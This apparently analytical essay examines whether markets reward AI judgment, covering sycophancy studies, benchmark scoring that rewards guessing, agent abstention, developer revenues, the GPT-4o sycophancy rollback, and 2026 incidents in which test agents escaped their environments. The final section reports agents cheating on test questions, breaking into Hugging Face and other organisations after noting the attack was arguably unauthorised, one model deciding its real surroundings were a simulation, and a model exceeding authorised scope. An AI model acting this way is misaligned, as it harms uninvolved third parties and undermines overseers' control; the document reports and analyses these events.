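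*Science* published the study in 2026, and *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on AI and mental health, calls it pivotal. Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Characterizing the spiral*, which discusses delusions associated with AI use, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. People with delusions may both write more and press the chatbot to agree, so the endorsement may not be what kept them talking. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* also measured associations, finding that students who saw their AI tutor as a flatterer tended to report more dependence on it, while those who said it challenged them tended to report less.

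### Whether users' preferences are to blame

Two papers from November 2026 disagree with the simplest account, that people like flattery and so training on their choices produces models that flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalysed three preference data sets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins in favour of validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Someone who picks a reply that agrees with a correct statement is rewarding accuracy, but an analysis that ignores validity would count that choice as a preference for sycophancy.

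*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Most of it was present after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Training on preferences often added little or nothing. The example answers also made up much more of the training data than the preference pairs did, and the four most sycophantic data sets in every family consisted of example answers. The paper concludes that developers' choices of data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences are. Sharma and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023, when they observed sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

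If this is right, developers could remove a good deal of sycophancy by choosing better examples, without overruling their raters. But the result concerns open models with published training recipes. Preferences might matter more for a company that trains on approval from its own users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. Such a company would also have a commercial reason to keep the sycophancy, whatever its cause, because users in Cheng and colleagues' study said they would return to a flattering model.

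### Advice that admits doubt

An AI model can lose users' trust by admitting that it isn't sure, just as it can by not flattering them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often. But they also got more questions right, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

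*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports eleven studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between advisers. People thought less of an adviser who was "not sure", but not of one who gave a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. A model that gives a 70 percent chance may therefore keep more of its users' trust than one that starts by apologizing for being unsure, even if both answers are equally honest.

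People paid to be accurate do not necessarily choose the better-calibrated adviser. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, paid people for accurately guessing strangers' weights from photographs and let them buy advice from competing advisers. Buyers favoured the more confident advisers, and competition led advisers to exaggerate their confidence. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence had a larger effect. The advisers were human and the game was short, so the result is only suggestive for AI products.

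Firms that use AI agents for years can learn things that volunteers in a short survey can't. Cheng and colleagues' participants spent 12 or 20 minutes on the task, paid nothing for the AI and never found out whether its advice had worked. In the earlier example, one agent makes a destructive error in 1 job out of 1,000 and the other in 1 out of 2,000. A firm that runs 10,000 jobs a month would expect about 120 such errors a year from the worse agent and 60 from the better one, a difference it would see clearly in its records. A firm that runs 100 jobs a month would expect about one error every ten months or one every twenty, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the firm could tell which agent was better.

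Long use could also reinforce the preference for flattery. Employees who like a flattering assistant may recommend renewing the contract, while the losses it causes appear in another department's budget. Half-hour experiments can't show whether a firm's records or its employees' ratings will influence its purchases more.

### Why guessing pays on a benchmark

Developers also compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks' scoring discourages models from answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models keep producing confident falsehoods, which AI researchers call hallucinations. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing never lowers a model's score and raises it on average if there is any chance of being right.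 For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point.

Now let a wrong answer cost *L* points. The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold *t*, the test designer sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score then becomes

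*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below. For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake.) A model that is 80 percent sure should answer, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. One that is 70 percent sure should abstain, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At a threshold of 90 percent the penalty rises to 9.

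OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the research, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The older model's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher. But if each correct answer added 1 point and each error subtracted 1, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51.

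Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine, SWE-bench, grades software repairs by running tests and scores a wrong repair the same as an admission of uncertainty. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses an AI grader with a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

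Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and an explanation that puts much of the blame on public leaderboards is convenient for a developer. OpenAI decides how to reward its models in training and can penalise errors there, whatever the leaderboards reward. OpenAI also says in its post that a model needs much less computing power to be calibrated than to be accurate, so a shortage of computing power is not much of an excuse. But a developer that trains its model not to answer when unsure would still have to publish lower accuracy than its rivals, and customers might think the model knows less.

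### Scores that penalise errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the work in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They measured how a simple precaution would affect published scores by asking four leading models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. In the cautious condition, each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The article reports accuracy and a "net score", which subtracts 1 point for each error, so accuracy minus net score gives the error rate.

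| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check lowered accuracy and raised the net score for every model. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by 10 points, a drop few companies would accept in a headline figure. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Gemini's normal answers would score 71 − 3 × 28 = −13 per 100 questions and its checked answers 61 − 3 × 9 = 34. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy in the table partly because it abstained on about a third of the questions even without the check, but its net score is slightly higher than those of GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers used default settings and warn against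 treating the experiment as a controlled comparison between models.

They then repeated the test with an "open rubric", where the question states how errors and abstentions are scored. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but not nearly enough. When the stated penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. The check improved the scores at every penalty. It helped slightly even when errors had no penalty, because the model then picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

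An open rubric lets the same model guess in a quiz and abstain in a hospital, but ordinary users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. The *Nature* article acknowledges that tests with unstated scoring have an advantage here. Training on open rubrics might therefore produce models that are careful only when the question mentions points. The title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), on stated scoring rules in open models, points to another problem. A model could abstain more often as the penalty rises but still skip the wrong questions.

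Tests that reward only abstention are also easy to game. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist. Across six core models, the rate of invented answers was 33.4 percent for questions about what a made-up term meant and 16.2 percent for questions about whether it existed. Evidently, some models questioned a term when asked whether it existed but still defined it when the question assumed it did. Gemma 3 invented answers 73.3 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3 percent. But models that abstained more on made-up terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of the apparent caution may be a general reluctance to answer. Scoring that penalizes wrong answers handles this better, because a model that never answers gets zero and one that knows something can score higher.

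Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, reports a calibration score alongside accuracy. But good calibration doesn't make answers useful or forecasts informative. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong and still have a perfect calibration score if it stated 0 percent confidence each time.

Developers do publish measures that count errors, though often in less prominent places. The OpenAI comparison of abstention and errors comes from the GPT-5 system card, a long technical document on the model's testing and safety. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 for the net score. They cite Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 as an example of plain SimpleQA accuracy being used as a headline figure, against the intentions of the test's designers. These are only a few examples, but a buyer who compares launch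 announcements will see accuracy first.

Independent testers can make errors more visible. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, whose main index subtracts points for wrong answers and gives zero points for abstentions. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57 percent on the test in April 2026 but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, so GPT-5.5 answered a little under 39 percent of all the questions wrongly. Both OpenAI and a competitor could truthfully use these results in advertising, OpenAI by citing the record accuracy and the competitor by citing the hallucination rate.

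### Agents that ask before they act

For an agent, asking the user a question is the equivalent of saying "I don't know", and a benchmark with nobody to answer counts the question as a failure. If an agent stops to ask in 10 percent of its test tasks, and would have completed 70 percent of those by guessing, asking lowers its completion rate by 7 percentage points. Readers can't tell from the score that the agent was being careful.

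Agents may complete more tasks when they can ask someone for missing information. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from SWE-bench problems and let agents ask a simulated user who had the full version. Interaction improved performance by up to 74 percent compared with working from the incomplete description alone. However, the models had trouble telling which descriptions were incomplete, so they often couldn't tell when to ask. The simulated user also doesn't get annoyed by too many questions, as a real one might. And the missing details concerned how to do the job, so an agent that learns to ask about them may still not ask before it deletes something.

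Under the penalty formula, a destructive command needs much more caution than a quiz question. In the earlier example, asking a person costs $5 and deleting a live volume costs $50,000. Going ahead without asking saves $5 if the volume is safe to delete and loses about 10,000 times as much if it isn't. With *L* = 10,000, the agent should act alone only if it is more than 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99 percent, sure that the volume is safe to delete. The example's 98 percent chance of safety is well below this threshold, though it would pass even the strictest one in the *Nature* experiment.

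Interruptions can cost much less than accidents. If the agent asks in 10 of every 100 jobs, the questions cost $50. If 1 job in 1,000 would otherwise end in a $50,000 accident, the expected damage over those 100 jobs is $5,000, so the questions pay for themselves if they prevent one accident in a hundred. This depends on someone reading them. A user who has approved thirty harmless requests in a row may approve the next one without looking, so an agent that asks about everything can be almost as dangerous as one that never asks.

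## What buyers and developers have paid for

Businesses and subscribers pay a great deal for AI, unlike volunteers in experiments, who pay nothing for the AI they rate. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Economists treat purchases as evidence of what people value, or "revealed preference", because buyers give something up to make them. These purchases show strong demand for agents that write code, but they are much weaker evidence of whether customers will pay for agents that foresee damage and hold back.

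### Revenue and what customers use

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a planned stock-market listing, gave the public its first detailed view of the company's accounts. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) describes an amendment a week later that added unaudited third-quarter results. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from an unnamed person's account of what the company told investors. The Information first reported them in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, adds that OpenAI declined to comment. The figure for OpenAI's operating loss comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which also relies on The Information.

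| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Basis | unnamed source | company filing, unaudited |

The two companies count revenue differently, so the gap between their revenues is uncertain. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anthropic records the fees it pays those resellers as a marketing expense, so its reported revenue is larger than it would be if it deducted them.

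More recent figures suggest that OpenAI's sales growth has paused. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reported that an earlier figure of about $70 billion had come down to $50 billion partly because of different accounting. It also put business customers at just over half of third-quarter revenue, but the article appeared on a small news site and needs confirmation.

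Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay, which doesn't show how much comes from coding. Usage charges brought in $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*, and fixed subscriptions brought in the rest. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year. That was about 18 percent of its total revenue, which was then running at $14 billion a year. Coding's full share was higher, because the makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor, also pay to use Claude.

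Spending per user also suggests that coding matters a great deal. In the third quarter, users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5 percent of those who did spent about 20 times as much. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* attributes the company's rise to its early decision to train models for coding. PYMNTS cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that the coding tool helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI in sales.

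Customers who have tried these products generally buy more of them. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Its "net revenue retention" was about 900 percent, meaning that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier would now spend about $900, after subtracting those who left. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that many customers can cut their spending at any time, so firms could have quickly spent less on an agent they found unreliable.

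### Skill and judgment in one purchase

A customer cannot buy a model's judgment separately from its task skill. Suppose a firm's monthly benefit from a model is

*V* = *aS* + *bJ*,

where *S* and *J* are scores for skill and judgment and *a* and *b* are what the firm would pay for one more point of each. A new version scores 10 points higher on skill and 5 points higher on judgment, and the firm turns out to be willing to pay $10,000 a month more for it. That fits a firm that values skill at $1,000 a point and judgment at nothing. It also fits one that values judgment at $2,000 a point and skill at nothing, or one that pays $500 for a point of skill and $1,000 for a point of judgment. If every new version improves both scores in the same proportion, no amount of sales data can distinguish these firms.

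An economist would want to compare models that differ in judgment but have the same skill and price. Developers could supply them by offering customers two versions of one model, trained to different standards of caution, and recording which version they keep. Without such a test, researchers could compare prices across many models and estimate statistically how much buyers pay for each characteristic, as economists do with houses. But the most skilled models tend to come from the same few companies, so brand, speed and security would complicate the comparison.

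Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140 percent in the second quarter, but growth slowed in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the practical quality of its models compared with OpenAI's, and also mentions problems with data retention and claims of a summer lull. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* suggests that demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation. Bloomberg cites OpenAI's "aggressive price cuts". Some customers may have left because a rival's agent showed better judgment, but their effect on quarterly revenue would be hard to separate from that of the other causes.

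Not every buyer wants more restraint. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. Mint thinks they probably include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers. Such customers would presumably prefer a model that asks fewer questions about their activities.

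Charging by usage also affects what a developer gains from better judgment. Suppose a job uses $10 of computing at the developer's prices, and the customer has to rerun one job in five because the agent misunderstood something, so the average cost is $12 a job. If the agent used an extra $1 of computing to check its work and only one job in twenty had to be rerun, the average would be $11.55 (1.05 × $11). The customer would save 45 cents a job, and the developer would lose that much revenue unless the customer ran more jobs in response. The developer still has good reason to offer the more careful agent when customers can easily switch. But the saving comes only from avoiding reruns, and the bill doesn't include any other damage the agent's mistakes cause.

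### Developers as their own customers

AI developers are also among the largest users of task skill. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Since April, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding stock-based pay. This overstates what Anthropic spends, since it pays only the cost of the computing. The average engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, though volume is a poor measure of useful work.

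Google has reported similar figures, defined differently. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In April 2025 he said that well over 30 percent of the code Google's engineers submitted involved accepting suggestions from AI. An engineer who accepts a suggested line delegates much less than one who has an agent plan and write a change by itself, so Google's figures and Anthropic's do not form a single trend.

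A developer has stronger reasons than most customers to value good judgment in its own agents. It suffers the damage when one of them breaks its systems, and it has enough records to compare rare errors across versions of a model. According to Rai, Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing the work of AI. If Claude could reliably identify its risky changes, those engineers could concentrate on them, and Anthropic would gain even if no customer paid extra. Customers could then get the improvement as a by-product. But an agent trained on Anthropic's own engineering work might not know when to stop in a hospital or a car rental firm.

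Spending on judgment is much harder to trace. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Developers do not normally publish how much of such a total goes to forecasting, calibration or restraint, or how many employees work on them. The categories also overlap. If a developer trains a coding agent to run its tests before declaring a job finished, the same computing improves both its completion rate and its caution. Anthropic also uses Claude to automate safety audits, so its internal usage figure includes some work on judgment.

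The closest thing to a public budget is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give its new "superalignment" team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The team was set up to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to this share, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The team's subject was broader than judgment in today's agents, but the episode suggests that a company can fail to deliver an announced share of computing power when other teams want the same machines.

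Anthropic has a reason besides customer demand to spend on better judgment. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI, but this duty sets no minimum for spending. Its founders will also keep a little over half the votes on most matters after the listing, which protects them from shareholders who object to such spending. Anthropic says it delayed training one powerful model over security concerns, but thezvi thinks the filing as a whole plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

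### How developers advertise their models

A company's advertising shows what it expects customers to care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both given customers figures on how cheaply their recent models work. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 at half the price of two of its other models, and aimed it at high-volume work such as processing invoices and entering data. Anthropic claims in its IPO filing that Claude Opus 5.5, released a month earlier, cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

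Anthropic does include judgment in its sales pitch. In the filing, it tells investors that businesses choose Claude partly because it is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. This is a seller's claim, but it suggests Anthropic thinks trustworthiness helps sell its models. An agent that follows such rules would be less likely to exceed the permission a user has given it. Still, the 40 percent price reduction is easier for a purchasing manager to use, because it can go into a budget, and the manager has no comparable way to value a promise of honesty.

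Better judgment may account for part of that 40 percent, since an agent that foresees a dead end wastes less computing. Lower prices, shorter answers or greater skill could also explain it, and a buyer who sees only the cost per task can't tell which is responsible.

The first of the filing's 88 risk factors is that Anthropic's models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. A business might hesitate to use Claude because of confident but false answers, changing usage limits, and the withdrawal of older models it has built its procedures around. US companies have a legal interest in disclosing such risks before they sell shares, so a prominent warning is weak evidence of how much a company spends on the problem.

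Anthropic also warns investors that the public may see it as "grouped with other industry participants and judged similarly". Akerlof's point about group reputation applies, because Anthropic recovers less of what it spends on care if customers blame every developer for one company's reckless agent.

Greater candour has featured in at least one major launch. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI emphasised coding, mathematics, writing and health, but also claimed that the model made fewer factual errors than its predecessors. It reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on questions designed to provoke them. OpenAI had good reason to mention this, because it had recently had to publicly withdraw a model that flattered users.

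### The GPT-4o update

A change in one product's manner is closer to an experiment than sales figures are, because the product's skill and price stay roughly the same. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of it praising foolish plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

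OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on the thumbs, the honest reply scores

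0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*,

and the flattering reply scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The honest reply wins as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although the main reward still prefers honesty as strongly as before.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements looked good.

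Many users were attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Users protested online, some saying they had lost a friend or a creative partner. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it within a week. On 15 August the company announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with touches such as "Good question", and said its tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

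The April rollback is the better evidence that there is a market for candour. Users complained about flattery without prompting from any outside body, and OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well in its trial. But the flattery was obvious enough for people to notice and share examples. A milder version might have kept its favourable ratings and stayed in the product, as Coefficient Giving's argument about mild flattery implies.

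The August protest is weak evidence that users wanted sycophancy. They were asking for the restored GPT-4o, not the April version, and they also had ordinary complaints about disrupted routines, new usage limits, and a launch-day fault that sent some questions to a weaker model. People can value warmth without wanting to hear that they are right. Even so, a company that makes its model blunter risks losing subscribers who find it cold, and OpenAI responded to that risk within days.

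When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Only paying customers could select it by then, so the share among people who had the choice was larger, perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Most users stayed with ChatGPT's default model. The developer's choice of default therefore matters more than the preferences of the people who protested, at least for users who rarely open the model menu.

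### What firms report about reliability

Businesses mostly complain about the cost of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. Altman called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that some organisations have already cut back because of usage charges. Forrester expects Anthropic to concentrate in the near term on making Claude Code cheaper to run.

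In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey published that November, 23 percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents, and another 39 percent said they were experimenting with them. Only 39 percent reported that AI had any effect on operating profit. These figures don't show whether firms are early in a long investment or are paying for agents that do a lot of work without saving much money.

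Poor judgment may account for some of the disappointing savings, because employees have to check what an agent does. Suppose a job takes an employee 60 minutes. An agent can do it for a fee equal to 5 minutes of the employee's pay, but the employee needs 45 minutes to check the result. The firm saves 10 minutes' pay, or 17 percent. If the agent could reliably identify the one job in three that needed checking, the average check would fall to 15 minutes and the saving would rise to 67 percent. The firm would have good reason to pay for that calibration, even though its managers might describe the problem as cost.

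In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and studied 20 cases in detail. They found that reliability was the main difficulty in development. About 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 percent of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Firms were already paying for judgment, but much of the money went to employees who supervised the agents. A developer whose agent could safely take fifty steps could compete for that money.

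Surveys about failure usually mix several causes. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Only the last of these has much to do with restraint. McKinsey's 2025 survey measured harm more directly. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had suffered some negative consequence of inaccurate AI, though the survey didn't show how much they would have paid to avoid it.

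### Contracts for dependable agents

The clearest sign of demand for judgment would be a higher price for an agent that makes fewer harmful mistakes at the same level of skill. Developers charge more for their stronger models, but those models are usually also more skilled. Some customers do pay for reliability, in the sense of keeping a service running. OpenAI has offered large customers a "Scale Tier" with a commitment to 99.9 percent uptime. Both parties can measure uptime, but they might disagree over whether an agent should have asked before it deleted something.

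Other sellers charge for results. Intercom, a customer-service software company, has charged $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent Fin resolves, and its competitor Sierra also ties its fees to outcomes. Customers don't pay for failed attempts, so the seller takes on some of the risk. This pricing is a form of the guarantee that Akerlof described, and a seller with a poor agent would earn little under it.

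But charging per resolution can also discourage restraint. If Fin passes a difficult question to a person, Intercom earns nothing. If Fin answers and the customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom counts the question as resolved, although the customer may have given up or believed a wrong answer. The fee then rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. The buyer's main protection is being able to review the conversations and cancel.

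A contract could correct this with the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. If the seller earned $0.99 for a correct resolution and paid back $2.97 for a wrong one, it would gain from answering only when its agent was more than 75 percent sure. The two companies would need to agree on a way to find wrong answers, perhaps by having an independent reviewer check a random sample. If each review costs $5 and they check 1 conversation in 100, reviewing adds 5 cents per conversation, about a twentieth of the fee. To keep the average penalty the same, the seller would have to pay back $297 for each wrong answer in the sample, which a small seller might find too risky.

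## What reckless agents have cost developers, and what insurers and courts add

A contract that penalises wrong answers protects only the customer who signs it. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the computer systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests. Both developers then delayed research and put more effort into safety, and California sued OpenAI. Reckless agents have therefore begun to cost their developers money, but developers can respond by confining agents more tightly instead of improving their judgment.

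### The incidents and their victims

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets and no other customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own customers lost nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

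TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive had decided not to sue OpenAI. He asked the company for $100 million worth of computing and the full records of what its agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. The $100 million is an opening demand and doesn't measure the damage.

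The agents were looking for solutions to their test questions, and the break-in was a bad decision even for that purpose. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised and went ahead, while others refused to take part.

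The test also gave the agents little reason to stop, because giving up on an impossible question would have scored zero, just as "I don't know" does on most benchmarks. The test had 898 questions, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the questions that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open. The earliest case dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack.

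In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 worked out that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then convinced itself that they were a simulation. A well-calibrated model would have kept some probability on both possibilities. Even a 5 percent chance of attacking a stranger's computers is a good reason to stop when the only gain is a test answer. But the evaluators had made the situation harder to judge. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the instructions wrongly told Claude it had no internet access, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website.

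Test agents reached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint against OpenAI cites incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation, and RubyGems, a library of shared code. Any harm to people who use these sites would be an externality.

Incidents that a developer keeps to itself don't hurt its reputation. According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told state investigators there had been more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that the higher figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

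### What the developers gave up

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release in response to the July attack. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the company as shifting resources towards safety, and OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But product work, most deployment and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

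A second pause followed on 20 September, after another research model got limited internet access during training. The pause covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had announced in August that staff should halt an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. California alleges that OpenAI's monitors detected the September agent within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours.

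OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. This is the most direct evidence so far that a developer will give up sales because of an agent's poor judgment. OpenAI still introduced a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October.

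A delay can easily cost more than the staff who work on the problem. Suppose a new model would add $300 million a month in revenue, and safety work delays it by a month. The developer loses that $300 million, minus what it would have spent serving those customers. Employing 150 engineers for three months, at $500,000 a year each, would cost about $19 million.

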